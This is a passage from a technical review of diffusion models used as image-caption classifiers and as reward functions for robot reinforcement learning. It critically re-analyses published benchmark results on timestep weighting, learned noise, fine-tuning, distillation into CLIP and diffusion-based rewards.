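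Jeong and colleagues built Self-Bench to measure such effects. It includes the self-generated pictures of coloured objects from their binding test and covers six categories of GenEval prompts, with four pictures per prompt from each model. Three raters marked each picture as good, ambiguous or wrong, and the researchers kept only those that all three marked as good. The classifier is given a picture and has to pick the prompt that produced it over several alternatives. For "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", the alternatives replace "left of" with "right of", "above" or "below".

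| Category | Captions to choose from | Accepted from SD 1.5 | Accepted from SD 2.0 | Accepted from SD 3-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | 271 of 320 | 271 of 320 | 314 of 320 |
| Two objects | 101 | 105 of 396 | 129 of 396 | 306 of 396 |
| Colour of one object | 10 | 219 of 376 | 263 of 376 | 314 of 376 |
| Colours of two objects | up to 100 | 18 of 400 | 36 of 400 | 252 of 400 |
| Position | 4 | 6 of 400 | 19 of 400 | 113 of 400 |
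| Counting | 4 | 98 of 320 | 111 of 320 | 230 of 320 |

A test is *in-domain* if the model being tested generated the picture and *cross-domain* if another model did. The next table compares the two newer models on accepted pictures. The last column gives the range for the five CLIP models on the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0.

| % correct | SD 3-m on its own pictures | SD 3-m on SD 2.0's | SD 2.0 on its own pictures | SD 2.0 on SD 3-m's | CLIP models on SD 2.0's |
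|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 100 | 87 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Two objects | 98 | 63 | 98 | 92 | 85–99 |
| Colour of one object | 98 | 90 | 98 | 87 | 93–98 |
| Position | 89 | 42 | 84 | 34 | 16–42 |
| Counting | 91 | 57 | 95 | 61 | 60–95 |

Stable Diffusion 3-m's performance drops the most when it is tested on images generated by other models. Jeong and colleagues report drops of 38 points on the two-object task and 33 to 40 points on colour and spatial tasks.

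The two-object results are the best evidence that the look of a picture matters. Stable Diffusion 3-m can recognise two objects, since it gets 98 per cent on its own pictures, but it gets only 57 per cent on the pictures from version 1.5 and 63 per cent on those from 2.0. The pictures from those versions are clear, because three people accepted them and the CLIP models name the objects in at least 85 per cent of them.

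The position results are harder to interpret. Only 6 of the 400 position pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed the filter, and none of the six shows one object to the right of another. Each picture changes the score by 17 points. Stable Diffusion 3-m got two of the six right with 30 timesteps and four with 100. Its cross-domain position scores come from 25 pictures, so the apparent drop of about 50 points is very uncertain.

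The opposite comparison has more pictures, with 113 accepted position pictures from Stable Diffusion 3-m. On these, version 1.5 scored 30 per cent, version 2.0 scored 34 per cent and the CLIP models scored 27 to 35 per cent, while guessing would score 25 per cent. The low scores may not be an effect of unfamiliar pictures, because versions 1.5 and 2.0 were also near chance on photographs and may be poor at judging position.

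### Recovering the prompt from a wrong picture

High in-domain accuracy might not show that a model recognises what is in a picture. A generator may leave subtle traces of the prompt in its output, which the same network could later detect. Jeong and colleagues rejected this explanation because the classifiers do better on accepted pictures than on the full set, although both should contain traces of the prompt.

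But we can also use their results to calculate accuracy on the rejected pictures alone. On position, Stable Diffusion 3-m was right on 72 per cent of all 400 pictures and 89 per cent of the 113 that passed the filter, so it must have picked the original prompt for about 65 per cent of the 287 that failed. For the colours of two objects, the same calculation gives about 84 per cent of 148 rejected pictures, with up to 100 captions to choose from.

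Some of these pictures may have been nearly right, because one rating of "ambiguous" was enough to exclude a picture. Still, the other models did far worse on the full set of position pictures, with versions 1.5 and 2.0 scoring 32 and 33 per cent and the CLIP models 26 to 37. So the model that made a picture can often recover the prompt even when people don't agree that the picture shows it. This probably accounts for part of the in-domain accuracy, so that accuracy is a poor estimate of how well the model would recognise an arrangement in a perfectly familiar photograph.

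How familiar an image is to a model also depends on its resolution. On counting images it had generated itself, Stable Diffusion 3-m was right 96 per cent of the time at full resolution and 58 per cent at a lower resolution. On position images it had generated, the figures were 94 and 71 per cent.

### The correlation between drawing and recognising

Jeong and colleagues also compared how often each model generated correct images with how often it matched those images to the right caption. The correlation was 0.77, which they take as a sign that better generators can be better classifiers on familiar images.

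The published accuracies reproduce that correlation if all 18 combinations of model and category count as separate points, so much of it comes from differences between the categories. Single objects are easier than positions both to draw and to recognise, which would produce a correlation even if all three models were equally good. Comparing the models only within each category lowers the correlation to about 0.53, which is still positive but depends on three models and some very small sets of pictures.

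### Why a better generator can score worse

Stable Diffusion 3-m draws complex scenes much better than the earlier versions, but it is less accurate on the ten benchmarks. Jeong and colleagues report an average accuracy of 39 per cent for 3-m and 43 per cent for the earlier versions.

Stable Diffusion 3 trails the earlier versions most on simple recognition. On VisMin items that replace one object with another, its text score is 46 per cent, against 79 and 80 for versions 1.5 and 2.0. On SugarCrepe's object items, it gets 72 per cent, against 85 and 87. On ASOB-Bench, it correctly identifies the object in only 42.1 per cent of the original photographs, against 91.4 per cent for version 2. Stable Diffusion 3 can draw all these objects, so it presumably encodes some information about what they look like. The more likely problem is that the score doesn't capture that information for these pictures.

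Jeong and colleagues attribute Stable Diffusion 3-m's errors to the gap between the benchmark pictures and those the model generates, which are usually glossy, high-resolution and centred on the object. They suspect that its training set, which was smaller and more strictly filtered than that of the older versions, made it less able to use certain noise levels. When they tested 3-m at single timesteps on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, its accuracy was zero at more than half of them. Version 2.0, tested on pictures from 3-m, got some answers right at every timestep. Weighting all timesteps equally mixes the useful ones with the useless ones, and choosing better weights recovers much of the lost accuracy.

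They also tried to close the gap in style. For each of two benchmarks, they trained a new token to represent the look of its pictures and added "in the style of" that token to every caption. Accuracy rose from 26.5 to 29.3 per cent on What'sUp A and fell from 59.1 to 57.1 per cent on swapped colours in rendered scenes. Either the token didn't capture the style properly or style is only a small part of the problem.

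Even among older versions of Stable Diffusion, the newer ones weren't always more accurate. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet rose from 51.7 per cent with version 1.1 to 59.6 with 1.5 and 61.4 with 2.0, then fell to 58.4 with 2.1. Accuracy on flower photographs also fell between the last two versions, from 66.3 to 59.4. They suggest that further training on pictures of 512 by 512 pixels made the model forget what it had learnt from smaller ones, which were closer to the test images. This explanation again relies on familiarity, but they didn't test it.

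Krojer and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL scored below even version 1.5 on most tasks. They suggest that drawing and responding to a new prompt are separate abilities, in which case the matching score may measure something narrower than understanding. Alternatively, the score may work as intended and reveal a weakness that measures of image quality miss. The results for Stable Diffusion 3-m favour the first interpretation, because its accuracy depends so much on where the picture came from and which timesteps count towards the score.

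Image quality and classification can also diverge for a more general reason. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out that a label contributes very little to the likelihood of a picture. With $C$ equally common classes, knowing the label saves at most $\log_2 C$ bits on average, or one bit for two equally likely captions, while a picture takes thousands of bits to describe. A generator can therefore reduce its training loss far more by improving textures and lighting than by learning which block is on top.

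They demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using a flow model, a type of generator whose likelihood can be calculated exactly. With ordinary training, the model classified 56.8 per cent of images correctly and needed an average of 3.47 bits to encode each number in an image. Adding a term that rewards correct classification raised accuracy to 83.2 per cent, but the model then needed 3.54 bits, which means it modelled the images slightly less well. Diffusion models train differently, but their loss also covers the whole picture, so the same argument should apply. It explains why a better generator need not be a better classifier, but not why Stable Diffusion 3-m became worse at naming objects.

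Other ways of using a generator don't show the same decline. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024) classifies a picture by comparing it with generated reference pictures of each class in the feature space of DINOv2, a separate image-recognition network. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.3, 1.5 and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, so the denoising error seems to be part of the problem. But DINOv2 does much of the recognition, so the result mainly shows that newer models generate more typical examples of each class.

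*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) instead has general image generators draw the answer to a visual task, such as a map of how far away each part of a scene is. Without extra training, the generators captured shape and content fairly well. Specialised models were more accurate on familiar kinds of images, but the generators were more competitive on unfamiliar ones and on tasks that need reasoning. Image generators can evidently use information about a picture they didn't make when they answer by drawing. Nobody seems to have compared this method with the denoising error on the same model and the same reversed captions.

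## Adjusting the score: timesteps, noise samples and fine-tuning

The plain diffusion classifier counts every timestep equally, draws its noise at random and leaves the network as its developers released it. Researchers have tried changing each of these, usually using labelled or captioned pictures. Another option is to leave the diffusion model unchanged and use its error to train CLIP.

| Adjustment | What changes | Data needed | Cost of scoring a new picture |
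|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timestep weights | How much each noise level counts | None from the target task | Unchanged |
| Learned timestep weights | How much each noise level counts | A small labelled share of the target task | Unchanged |
| Learned noise | The noise added to the picture | 1 to 16 labelled pictures per class | One pass per caption |
| Fine-tuning | The diffusion model's weights | 109,000 captioned pictures from another source | Unchanged |
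| Distillation | CLIP's weights | 118,000 captioned pictures from another source | One CLIP comparison |

### Why very low and very high noise carry little information

Changing the timestep weights means replacing the plain average with

$$D_w(x,c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\!\left[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right],$$

where a larger $w_t$ makes timestep $t$ count for more.

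At very low noise, both blocks are visible, so the network can estimate the noise well without using the caption. At very high noise, almost nothing of the photograph remains, so the caption strongly influences the estimate. But "a red block on a blue block" fits many pictures, with the stack at any position and size. The network's best estimate is an average over all of them, which may be hardly closer to this photograph than the average for the reversed caption.

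Jeong and colleagues illustrated this with a picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear. They added noise to it and had Stable Diffusion 3-m remove the noise, given either a correct or an incorrect caption. On that model's timestep scale from 0 to 1, starting from $t = 0.1$ gave nearly the same picture under both captions. Starting from 0.96 gave pictures that followed the caption but no longer resembled the original. The caption changed the content while the original layout survived only when starting between about 0.73 and 0.93. This range comes from a single picture, so it may differ for others.

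Other work fits this account. *ELROND* (2026) measured the gradient that reaches a word of the prompt and found that it generally grows with the noise level and peaks at the highest level. The text therefore has the most influence when the picture has almost disappeared, but that doesn't make the error there a good guide to the right caption. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) cites earlier work in which features emerge in a middle "content phase", after the coarse phase and before the final cleanup.

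The choice of error measure also affects how much each timestep counts. For Stable Diffusion 3, the squared error in the noise equals the squared error in the estimated clean picture times $((1-t)/t)^2$. This factor is 81 at $t = 0.1$, 1/16 at 0.8 and 1/576 at 0.96. Errors in the estimated picture are much larger at high noise, which partly offsets the factor's decrease. Even so, weighting the noise error equally across timesteps may give too little influence to the range where the caption matters most.

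### Fixed weights

Li and colleagues give every timestep a weight of 1. Clark and Jaini first learned weights from labelled pictures. They divided the timesteps into 20 equal bins, averaged the error in each and fitted a logistic regression that predicted the class from the 20 averages. They then looked for a simple function that resembled the weights for CIFAR-100 and used it on every dataset. This function is $w_t = \exp(-7t)$ in their main text and $\exp(-6t)$ in their appendix, with $t$ running from 0 to 1.

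They compared four weightings on Caltech101, a set of photographs that they had not used to design the function.

| Weighting, % correct on Caltech101 | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on the noise error | 56.1 | 71.4 |
| Weights from the likelihood bound | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Exponential function | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| Learned weights | 70.2 | 73.1 |

The choice matters a lot for Imagen, which classifies poorly at very low noise, and little for Stable Diffusion.

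The exponential function mildly favours high noise when converted into a weight on the noise error, although it seems to favour low noise strongly. Clark and Jaini apply it to the error in the clean picture, so the conversion means multiplying it by $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$. With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, this gives about 0.06 at $t = 0.1$, 0.08 at 0.5 and 0.13 at 0.9.

Jeong and colleagues also tested $\exp(-7t)$, but they appear to have applied it directly to the noise error, so the weight on that error falls by a factor of 270 between $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.9$. Accuracy on SPEC's counting task dropped to 11 or 12 per cent, which is chance level, for all three versions of Stable Diffusion. With this weighting, Stable Diffusion 3-m did worse than with equal weights on eight of nine tasks, but improved from 60 to 75 per cent on swapped colours. These results are evidence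 against relying on low noise, not against Clark and Jaini's weighting.

The weighting from a model's own training isn't a safe default either. When Jeong and colleagues used it for Stable Diffusion 3-m, accuracy never exceeded 11 per cent on pictures made by other models. Some of those tasks have only four captions, so guessing would get 25 per cent. Unless the code had an error, accuracy that far below chance means the matching score systematically favours wrong captions.

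### Weights learned from the target task

Jeong and colleagues also learned separate weights for each model and task. They used 5 per cent of a benchmark's items for training, another 5 per cent for validation and the rest for testing. Bayes' rule gives each caption a probability as before, but from the weighted error, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct captions more probable. To avoid overfitting, they made the weights a cubic function of $t$, which has only four parameters. The network doesn't change. Fitting the weights takes less than a minute for a dataset of under 1,000 items, not counting the time needed to compute the errors.

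| Change in accuracy, points | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, colours of two objects swapped | +9 | +8 | +35 |
| CLEVR, spatial | −3 | +2 | +16 |
| What'sUp A | −1 | +4 | +12 |
| What'sUp B | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| COCO, position | +5 | +5 | +4 |
| GQA, position | +5 | +1 | +5 |
| SPEC, counting | +2 | 0 | +5 |

The older versions of Stable Diffusion gain between 2 and 3 points on average, and Stable Diffusion 3-m gains almost 12. Its accuracy rises from 63 to 98 per cent on swapped colours and from 30 to 42 per cent on What'sUp A. It gains most on pictures that look least like the ones it generates, so the weights seem to offset part of the domain gap.

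Four numbers can't store which colour belongs to which object, so the 98 per cent shows that the model's errors already contained this information. The What'sUp result is much weaker. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on that task, so by the detect-or-guess calculation the tuned model detects the relation on about 23 per cent of items. None of the seven tasks comes from Winoground or ARO, so the experiment doesn't show whether better weights help with reversed captions.

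Dropping the low timesteps doesn't reproduce the gain. With only the upper half of the timesteps, Stable Diffusion 3-m scored 31 per cent on What'sUp A and 59 per cent on swapped colours, about the same as or worse than with all timesteps. The upper half still includes the noisiest timesteps, and the best range differs between tasks.

Jeong and colleagues report even larger gains on pictures from other generators, such as a rise from 33 to 95 per cent on position. They present these as upper bounds, because they fitted a separate weight for every timestep and tested the weights on the same pictures they had used to fit them. The two other generators produced only 25 accepted position pictures, which is fewer than the number of weights, so a nearly perfect fit would be unsurprising.

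### Whether a tuned score is still zero-shot

A *zero-shot* method uses no labelled examples from the task it is tested on. Learned weights are therefore not zero-shot, so Clark and Jaini left them out of their main results, although the weights raised accuracy by about 1 point on average. Their exponential function is a borderline case because its shape comes from labelled CIFAR-100 pictures, but they did not adjust it for other datasets.

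The diffusion model scored 98 per cent on swapped colours after tuning with labelled examples, while CLIP scored 49 to 53 per cent without any. Koishigarina and colleagues recovered some of CLIP's information about colour binding with one linear transformation, so a fair comparison would give both models the same examples.

Reusing weights from another task would require no new labels. Clark and Jaini found that weights learned on one dataset usually worked well on others, but they were classifying pictures by their main content. On the tests of arrangement, the weights that Jeong and colleagues learned differed widely between models and tasks. They also don't mention requiring the weights to be positive. With a negative weight, a caption would score better when the model predicted the noise worse at that timestep, so the score could no longer be justified as an estimate of likelihood.

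Higher accuracy on one set of pictures can also hide a bias. The high timesteps that Fathi and colleagues chose for better accuracy on attributes are also where the error on natural-colour pictures shifts to the wrong object. On unnatural colours, the error instead concentrates on the right object above about timestep 600. Weights learned from pictures of purple carrots could therefore favour timesteps that encourage misbinding on pictures of orange ones. The risk depends on how far the error maps reflect the difference between two captions, which Fathi and colleagues did not measure directly. A tuning set should still include both typical and untypical combinations.

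### Learning the noise

A random noise sample may hide the part of the picture that distinguishes the captions, or it may hide something irrelevant. Researchers usually compensate by averaging over many samples. In *Noise Matters*, Wang and Chen (2025) instead learn a noise array that hides the useful parts, so that one sample can replace several.

Their method, NoOp, fixes the timestep at 500 and learns two things from labelled pictures. The first is one noise array $\epsilon$ for the whole dataset. The second is a small network $U$ that takes a picture $x$ and produces an adjustment to the noise for that picture:

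$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon + U(x)$$

The program adds $\epsilon^*$ to the picture, runs the frozen diffusion model once for each class and uses the negative of each error as the score for that class. These scores are nearly equal, so the program rescales them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before computing the classification loss. Training then changes $\epsilon$ and $U$ to raise the score of the correct class.

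The learned noise shifted as expected, towards coarse patterns on CIFAR-10, where overall shape usually distinguishes the classes, and towards fine patterns on a dataset of textures. It remained close to ordinary noise, with a log density of −23,479, compared with −23,265 for a random sample. For arrays of this size, −23,479 is about two and a half standard deviations below average.

| ImageNet | % correct | Total time, hours on 32 graphics cards |
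|---|---|---|
| One random noise sample | 17.3 | 30.6 |
| Five random noise samples | 25.9 | 153.0 |
| Learned noise, 4 pictures per class | 26.3 | 32.2 |
| Learned noise, 16 pictures per class | 29.1 | 37.0 |

One learned noise sample matches the accuracy of five random ones with about a fifth of the computation, but all of these accuracies are low. Li and colleagues got 61.4 per cent on ImageNet from Stable Diffusion 2.0 by using many noise samples at many timesteps. Wang and Chen's CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that the timesteps account for much of the difference. Spreading five random samples over five timesteps raised accuracy by around 23 points without training, while learning the noise at one timestep raised it by roughly 16. Combining the two gave 5.4 points more than the untrained five-timestep version.

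The learned noise also transfers imperfectly. Noise trained on ImageNet gave higher accuracy than five random samples on six of eight other datasets, but lowered it by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on STL-10, a similar dataset. The average gain over all eight was 2.9 points. Learning the noise also worked with a flow-matching version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, where training on 16 pictures per class raised accuracy on pet breeds from 56.2 to 63.9 per cent.

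Wang and Chen tested only ordinary classification, including textures and satellite pictures, so it isn't clear that the method would help with arrangements. The method could reduce the influence of the background by concentrating the noise on the blocks. But because the small network receives the picture and controls the noise, it could learn to recognise the class itself and encode information about it in the noise, which can't happen with random noise. The score would then depend partly on a new classifier trained on a handful of examples.

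### Fine-tuning with hard negatives

Ordinary diffusion training uses only captions that belong to their pictures. Krojer and colleagues added wrong captions, made by swapping words of the same type, and wrong pictures that CLIP considers similar to the right one. With $L_{\text{pos}}$ for the error of the correct pair and $L_{\text{neg}}$ for the negative of the wrong pair's error, their loss is

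$$L = L_{\text{pos}} + \operatorname{clip}\big(L_{\text{neg}},\ |\lambda L_{\text{pos}}|\big).$$

The clip keeps the second term between $-\lambda L_{\text{pos}}$ and $\lambda L_{\text{pos}}$, and the experiments use $\lambda = 1$. If the right caption has an error of 305 and the wrong one 300, the loss is $305 - 300 = 5$, and training can reduce it by lowering the first error or raising the second. Once the wrong caption's error exceeds the right one's, raising it further does not reduce the loss. The clip is meant to prevent the collapse to chance that occurred without it.

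Krojer and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures from MS-COCO, but not on the other benchmarks. The first pair of results in the table uses 250 draws per image and caption. The last three columns come from a comparison with 10 draws, which separates the effect of the new pictures from that of the wrong pairs.

| % correct | Before, 250 draws | After, 250 draws | Before, 10 draws | Correct pairs only, 10 draws | With wrong pairs, 10 draws |
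|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, average | 67.9 | 73.3 | 65.7 | 67.1 | 67.0 |
| ARO attribution | 62.9 | 67.6 | 59.2 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| ARO relation | 50.0 | 52.3 | 49.8 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
| Winoground text score | 37.5 | 39.5 | 32.3 | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Winoground image score | 10.2 | 12.3 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Flickr30K image selection | 61.5 | 66.1 | 46.1 | 48.2 | 49.4 |

The gains on CLEVR and ARO attribution are worthwhile, but the 2-point gain on Winoground's text score amounts to only eight items. The tuned model still scores close to chance on ARO relation.

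In the comparison with 10 draws, training on correct pairs alone did as well as training with hard negatives, or better, on every row except Flickr30K. Much of the improvement may therefore come from MS-COCO's captions, which are cleaner than the web captions Stable Diffusion trained on, rather than from the hard negatives. The clearest benefit came from using only wrong pictures as negatives, which raised Flickr30K image selection to 52.9 per cent. However, this training closely resembled the Flickr30K test, since both use CLIP to find similar pictures.

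On 105 complex prompts, people judged the fine-tuned model's pictures closer to the text almost twice as often as the original model's. More recent fine-tuning work has concentrated on generation. *CTCal* (2026) adds a loss that uses the model at timestep 0 as a teacher for the same model at noisier timesteps. The weight of this loss grows in proportion to the noise, because the ordinary loss does less to align text and picture at noisier timesteps. Its tests measure whether generated pictures follow their prompts, and the earlier results for Stable Diffusion 3-m are a reason not to assume that the matching score improves too.

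### Using attention as the score

*Discffusion* (2023) computes its attention score by combining the attention values $a_i$ as $\log\sum_i \exp(a_i)$, a smooth version of the maximum, so strong attention at a few positions counts for more than weak attention everywhere. This could help with small objects, which contribute little to an error summed over the whole picture. The method is designed for few-shot learning, in which a model adapts to a task from a few labelled examples.

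On pictures that each model had generated itself, Jeong and colleagues found the attention score clearly worse than the denoising error for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about equal to it for the other two versions. They seem to have tested the score without the few-shot training, so the result doesn't settle how well the full method works. On real pictures, it did better on some position tasks and worse on others, and it scored high on shuffled captions but not on Winoground. A researcher would therefore need labelled examples even to decide whether to use it.

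### Distilling the denoising error into CLIP

Fine-tuning a diffusion model doesn't make its score faster to compute. Basu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Knowledge from Text-to-Image Generative Models Improves Visio-Linguistic Reasoning in CLIP*, tried to transfer the diffusion model's abilities to CLIP instead. They found that computing the diffusion score with only 50 samples took 18 times as long as running CLIP. Once CLIP has been trained this way, scoring a picture takes a single comparison of CLIP vectors.

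Their method takes CLIP's image vector $f(x)$ and uses a linear map $h$ to turn it into an array of the size of Stable Diffusion's latent. Stable Diffusion then receives this array in place of the real latent, together with the correct caption $c$, and its error becomes an additional loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\!\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(h(f(x)),t,c) - \epsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

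Training leaves Stable Diffusion frozen and changes the map $h$ and a small set of CLIP's weights, about 8 million parameters in total. It takes about six hours on one graphics card. The additional loss can decrease if CLIP's image vector includes details that fit the caption, such as where the objects are. The loss doesn't compare right captions with wrong ones, and it doesn't act directly on CLIP's text encoder, because Stable Diffusion processes the caption with its own text encoder.

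| % correct | Winoground text, original | Winoground text, ordinary fine-tuning | Winoground text, distilled | ARO relation, original → distilled | ARO attribution, original → distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 24 | 23 | 31 | 52 → 53.5 | 62 → 63 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30 | 28 | 32 | 50 → 53 | 61 → 62 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28 | 26 | 29.5 | 53 → 55 | 61 → 64 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger images | 27 | 23 | 28.5 | 53 → 54 | 61 → 63 |
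| CLIP RN50 | 25 | 24 | 26.5 | 53 → 55 | 63 → 66 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same MS-COCO pictures made every model slightly worse on Winoground, so the improvement must come from the additional loss. Four of the five models gained only six to eight items, while ViT-B/16 gained 28. Basu and colleagues chose the learning rate and $\lambda$ using ViT-B/16 and reused them for the other models, which may explain part of the difference.

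Using a better teacher model, Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4, raised the distilled CLIP models' Winoground scores to between 28 and 35 per cent. Using thirty times as many training pictures made almost no difference. Training CLIP to imitate the diffusion model's output for the picture, without passing the error back through the network, lowered ViT-B/16's score from 24 to 23 per cent.

Distillation is unlikely to add an ability that the teacher's score lacks. It did not help on ARO's shuffled captions, where the denoising error itself does poorly. On ARO relation, the best distilled models are only 5 points above guessing. A distilled CLIP would be fast enough to score every camera image, but on this evidence it would still often score the wrong stack higher.

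## Using the score as a reward for a described arrangement

Using the score as a reward is an image-selection problem because it compares images under one fixed prompt, such as "a red block on a blue block". Reinforcement learning adjusts the robot arm's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that the arm produces high-scoring scenes more often. If the wrong stack scores higher under the prompt, the arm will learn to build it, even if the right caption would score highest for every image.

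### How TADPoLe computes a reward

Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, used an unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a reward. Their method, TADPoLe, takes one camera image $x$ after every action and adds noise $\epsilon$ to it. The network then estimates the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once with no prompt, written $\varnothing$. Two terms follow from these estimates:

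$$r_{\text{align}} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\rVert^2$$

$$r_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) - \epsilon\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon\rVert^2$$

The reward is

$$r = \operatorname{symlog}(2000\,r_{\text{align}}) + \operatorname{symlog}(200\,r_{\text{rec}}),$$

where $\operatorname{symlog}(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\ln(1+|z|)$ keeps large values from dominating.

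The reconstruction term $r_{\text{rec}}$ is the normalised score, computed from a single noise sample at one timestep between 400 and 500. The alignment term $r_{\text{align}}$ has the same form as Kong and colleagues' second estimator, so it counts shifts away from the truth as well as towards it. Its weight is ten times that of $r_{\text{rec}}$.

That weighting looks risky for the blocks in an idealised calculation. Suppose the noise hides the colours, so the estimate without a prompt lies halfway between the two stacks. Suppose also that each caption moves the estimate all the way to its own stack, and let $q$ be the squared length of that move. The alignment term is $q$ for both stacks. The reconstruction term is $q$ for the correct stack, because the prompt removes the whole error. For the wrong stack it is $-3q$, because the prompt doubles the error and so quadruples its square.

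With an invented value of 0.0004 for $q$, the right stack gets a reward of 0.66 and the wrong one 0.37. But $q$ grows with the area the blocks cover. If the wrong stack appears twice as wide and twice as high, its $q$ is four times as large and its reward rises to 0.76, above the right stack's 0.66. Using the reconstruction term alone would avoid this error, since that term is negative for the wrong stack at any size.

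Luo and colleagues chose the weights for the alignment and reconstruction terms using a simulated humanoid. Swapping the weights, so that the reconstruction term had ten times the weight of the alignment term, left the humanoid's standing score almost unchanged (249.8 against 262.2) but reduced its walking score from 226.3 to 2.7. The alignment term evidently helped the humanoid walk. No published experiment shows whether it would help or hurt with two blocks.

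### What agents learnt from it

TADPoLe worked well for some poses. A humanoid trained on "a person standing" reached 254 points on the simulator's standing reward. Training directly on that reward gave 288, and a CLIP-based reward gave 247. For walking, Luo and colleagues used Video-TADPoLe, which applies the same formula to short sequences of frames with a text-to-video model. The humanoid got 146 points, compared with 275 when trained on the simulator's reward.

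They also tried TADPoLe on 12 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In these experiments, the simulator also gave the agent a sparse success signal, an extra reward whenever it completed the task. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs.

| Success rate, % | Success signal alone | With TADPoLe | With CLIP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 0 | 40.0 | 0 |
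| Opening a window | 94.3 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Closing a window | 93.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| Pushing a mug towards a coffee machine | 46.3 | 18.6 | 4.0 |
| Pushing a ball into a net | 12.7 | 25.0 | 5.3 |
| Placing an object on a shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inserting a peg into a slot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 12 tasks | 50.6 | 42.2 | 20.8 |

TADPoLe did twice as well as the CLIP reward, but on average the agents did better with the success signal alone. The paper's main results give TADPoLe an average of 50.6 per cent over ten tasks, leaving out the shelf and peg tasks, which no method solved. The success signal alone averages 60.7 per cent on the same ten. TADPoLe's best case is opening a door, where the spread of its results suggests that four of the ten runs learnt the task completely and six did not learn it at all.

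None of these tasks requires distinguishing a scene from the same scene with two objects swapped. The mug and the coffee machine, for example, can't trade places. The closest test used the prompts "a person standing with hands above head" and "a person standing with hands on hips". The humanoid learnt a different pose for each, which Luo and colleagues confirmed by looking at the results. But the prompts contain different words, so success doesn't depend on word order. Luo and colleagues also warn that the reward may reflect the noun in a prompt but not the goal, which could leave the agent standing still.

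### Rewards from video models

In a follow-up, *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (2025), Luo, Zeng and colleagues applied the Video-TADPoLe reward to nine Meta-World tasks. The general video model AnimateDiff had been trained on few images like Meta-World's, so they combined its noise estimates with those of a small model trained on 25 videos from each of seven tasks. Only two of those seven were among the nine test tasks.

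Average success was 39.8 per cent with AnimateDiff alone, 30.2 with the small model alone and 68.3 with the best combination. AnimateLCM, another general model, improved similarly, from 37.5 to 65.2. Familiarity with the scene therefore matters for rewards, as it does for caption selection. Results still varied between runs. Success at opening a door averaged 65.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 56.8, consistent with two nearly perfect runs and one complete failure. The tasks again involved doors, windows, drawers and single objects to push, with no swapped arrangements.

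In *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested TADPoLe on five harder tasks, including moving an object between bins and placing one on a shelf, and concluded that it failed to provide useful rewards. In the bin task, the arm never touched the object. They used a different learning algorithm and shorter episodes, so the reward may not be the only cause of the failure.

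Their own method, GenReward, has a video model generate a film of the finished task and rewards the agent for resembling it. Adding this reward to the simulator's detailed reward raised the total return on the shelf task from 154 to 814. On a pick-and-place task, the agent got 796 with ordinary films, 574 with faulty films in which objects jumped from place to place, and 454 with the simulator's reward alone. Because even the faulty films helped, the gains don't show that the agent was following the exact arrangement in the film.

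*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does not use the simulator's reward. Its model generates eight frames in each of three camera views, and the agent gets a higher reward for matching later frames, provided it passes through the earlier ones. Chen, Li and colleagues report that average success rose by 49.1 per cent on 11 Meta-World tasks and by 29.0 per cent on two real-robot tasks. Other diffusion rewards use no generated goal. *Dream2Reward* (2026) lists examples based on how probable a video is, how uncertain the model is about the next frames, and how closely the agent's behaviour resembles an expert's.

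One practical advantage of a generated goal, inferred here rather than reported, is that a person can watch the film before training starts and reject it if the wrong block is on top. This check is useful because generators often draw spatial relations wrongly. Even a film that passes may give a poor reward, because both stacks may resemble it almost equally when they differ only in the small area that the blocks cover.

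### CLIP and multimodal language models as rewards

CLIP similarity works as a reward for some simple goals. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the CLIP reward in the Meta-World comparison, found that larger CLIP models gave much better rewards. The CLIP reward also followed the true reward more closely when it used a baseline description for comparison.

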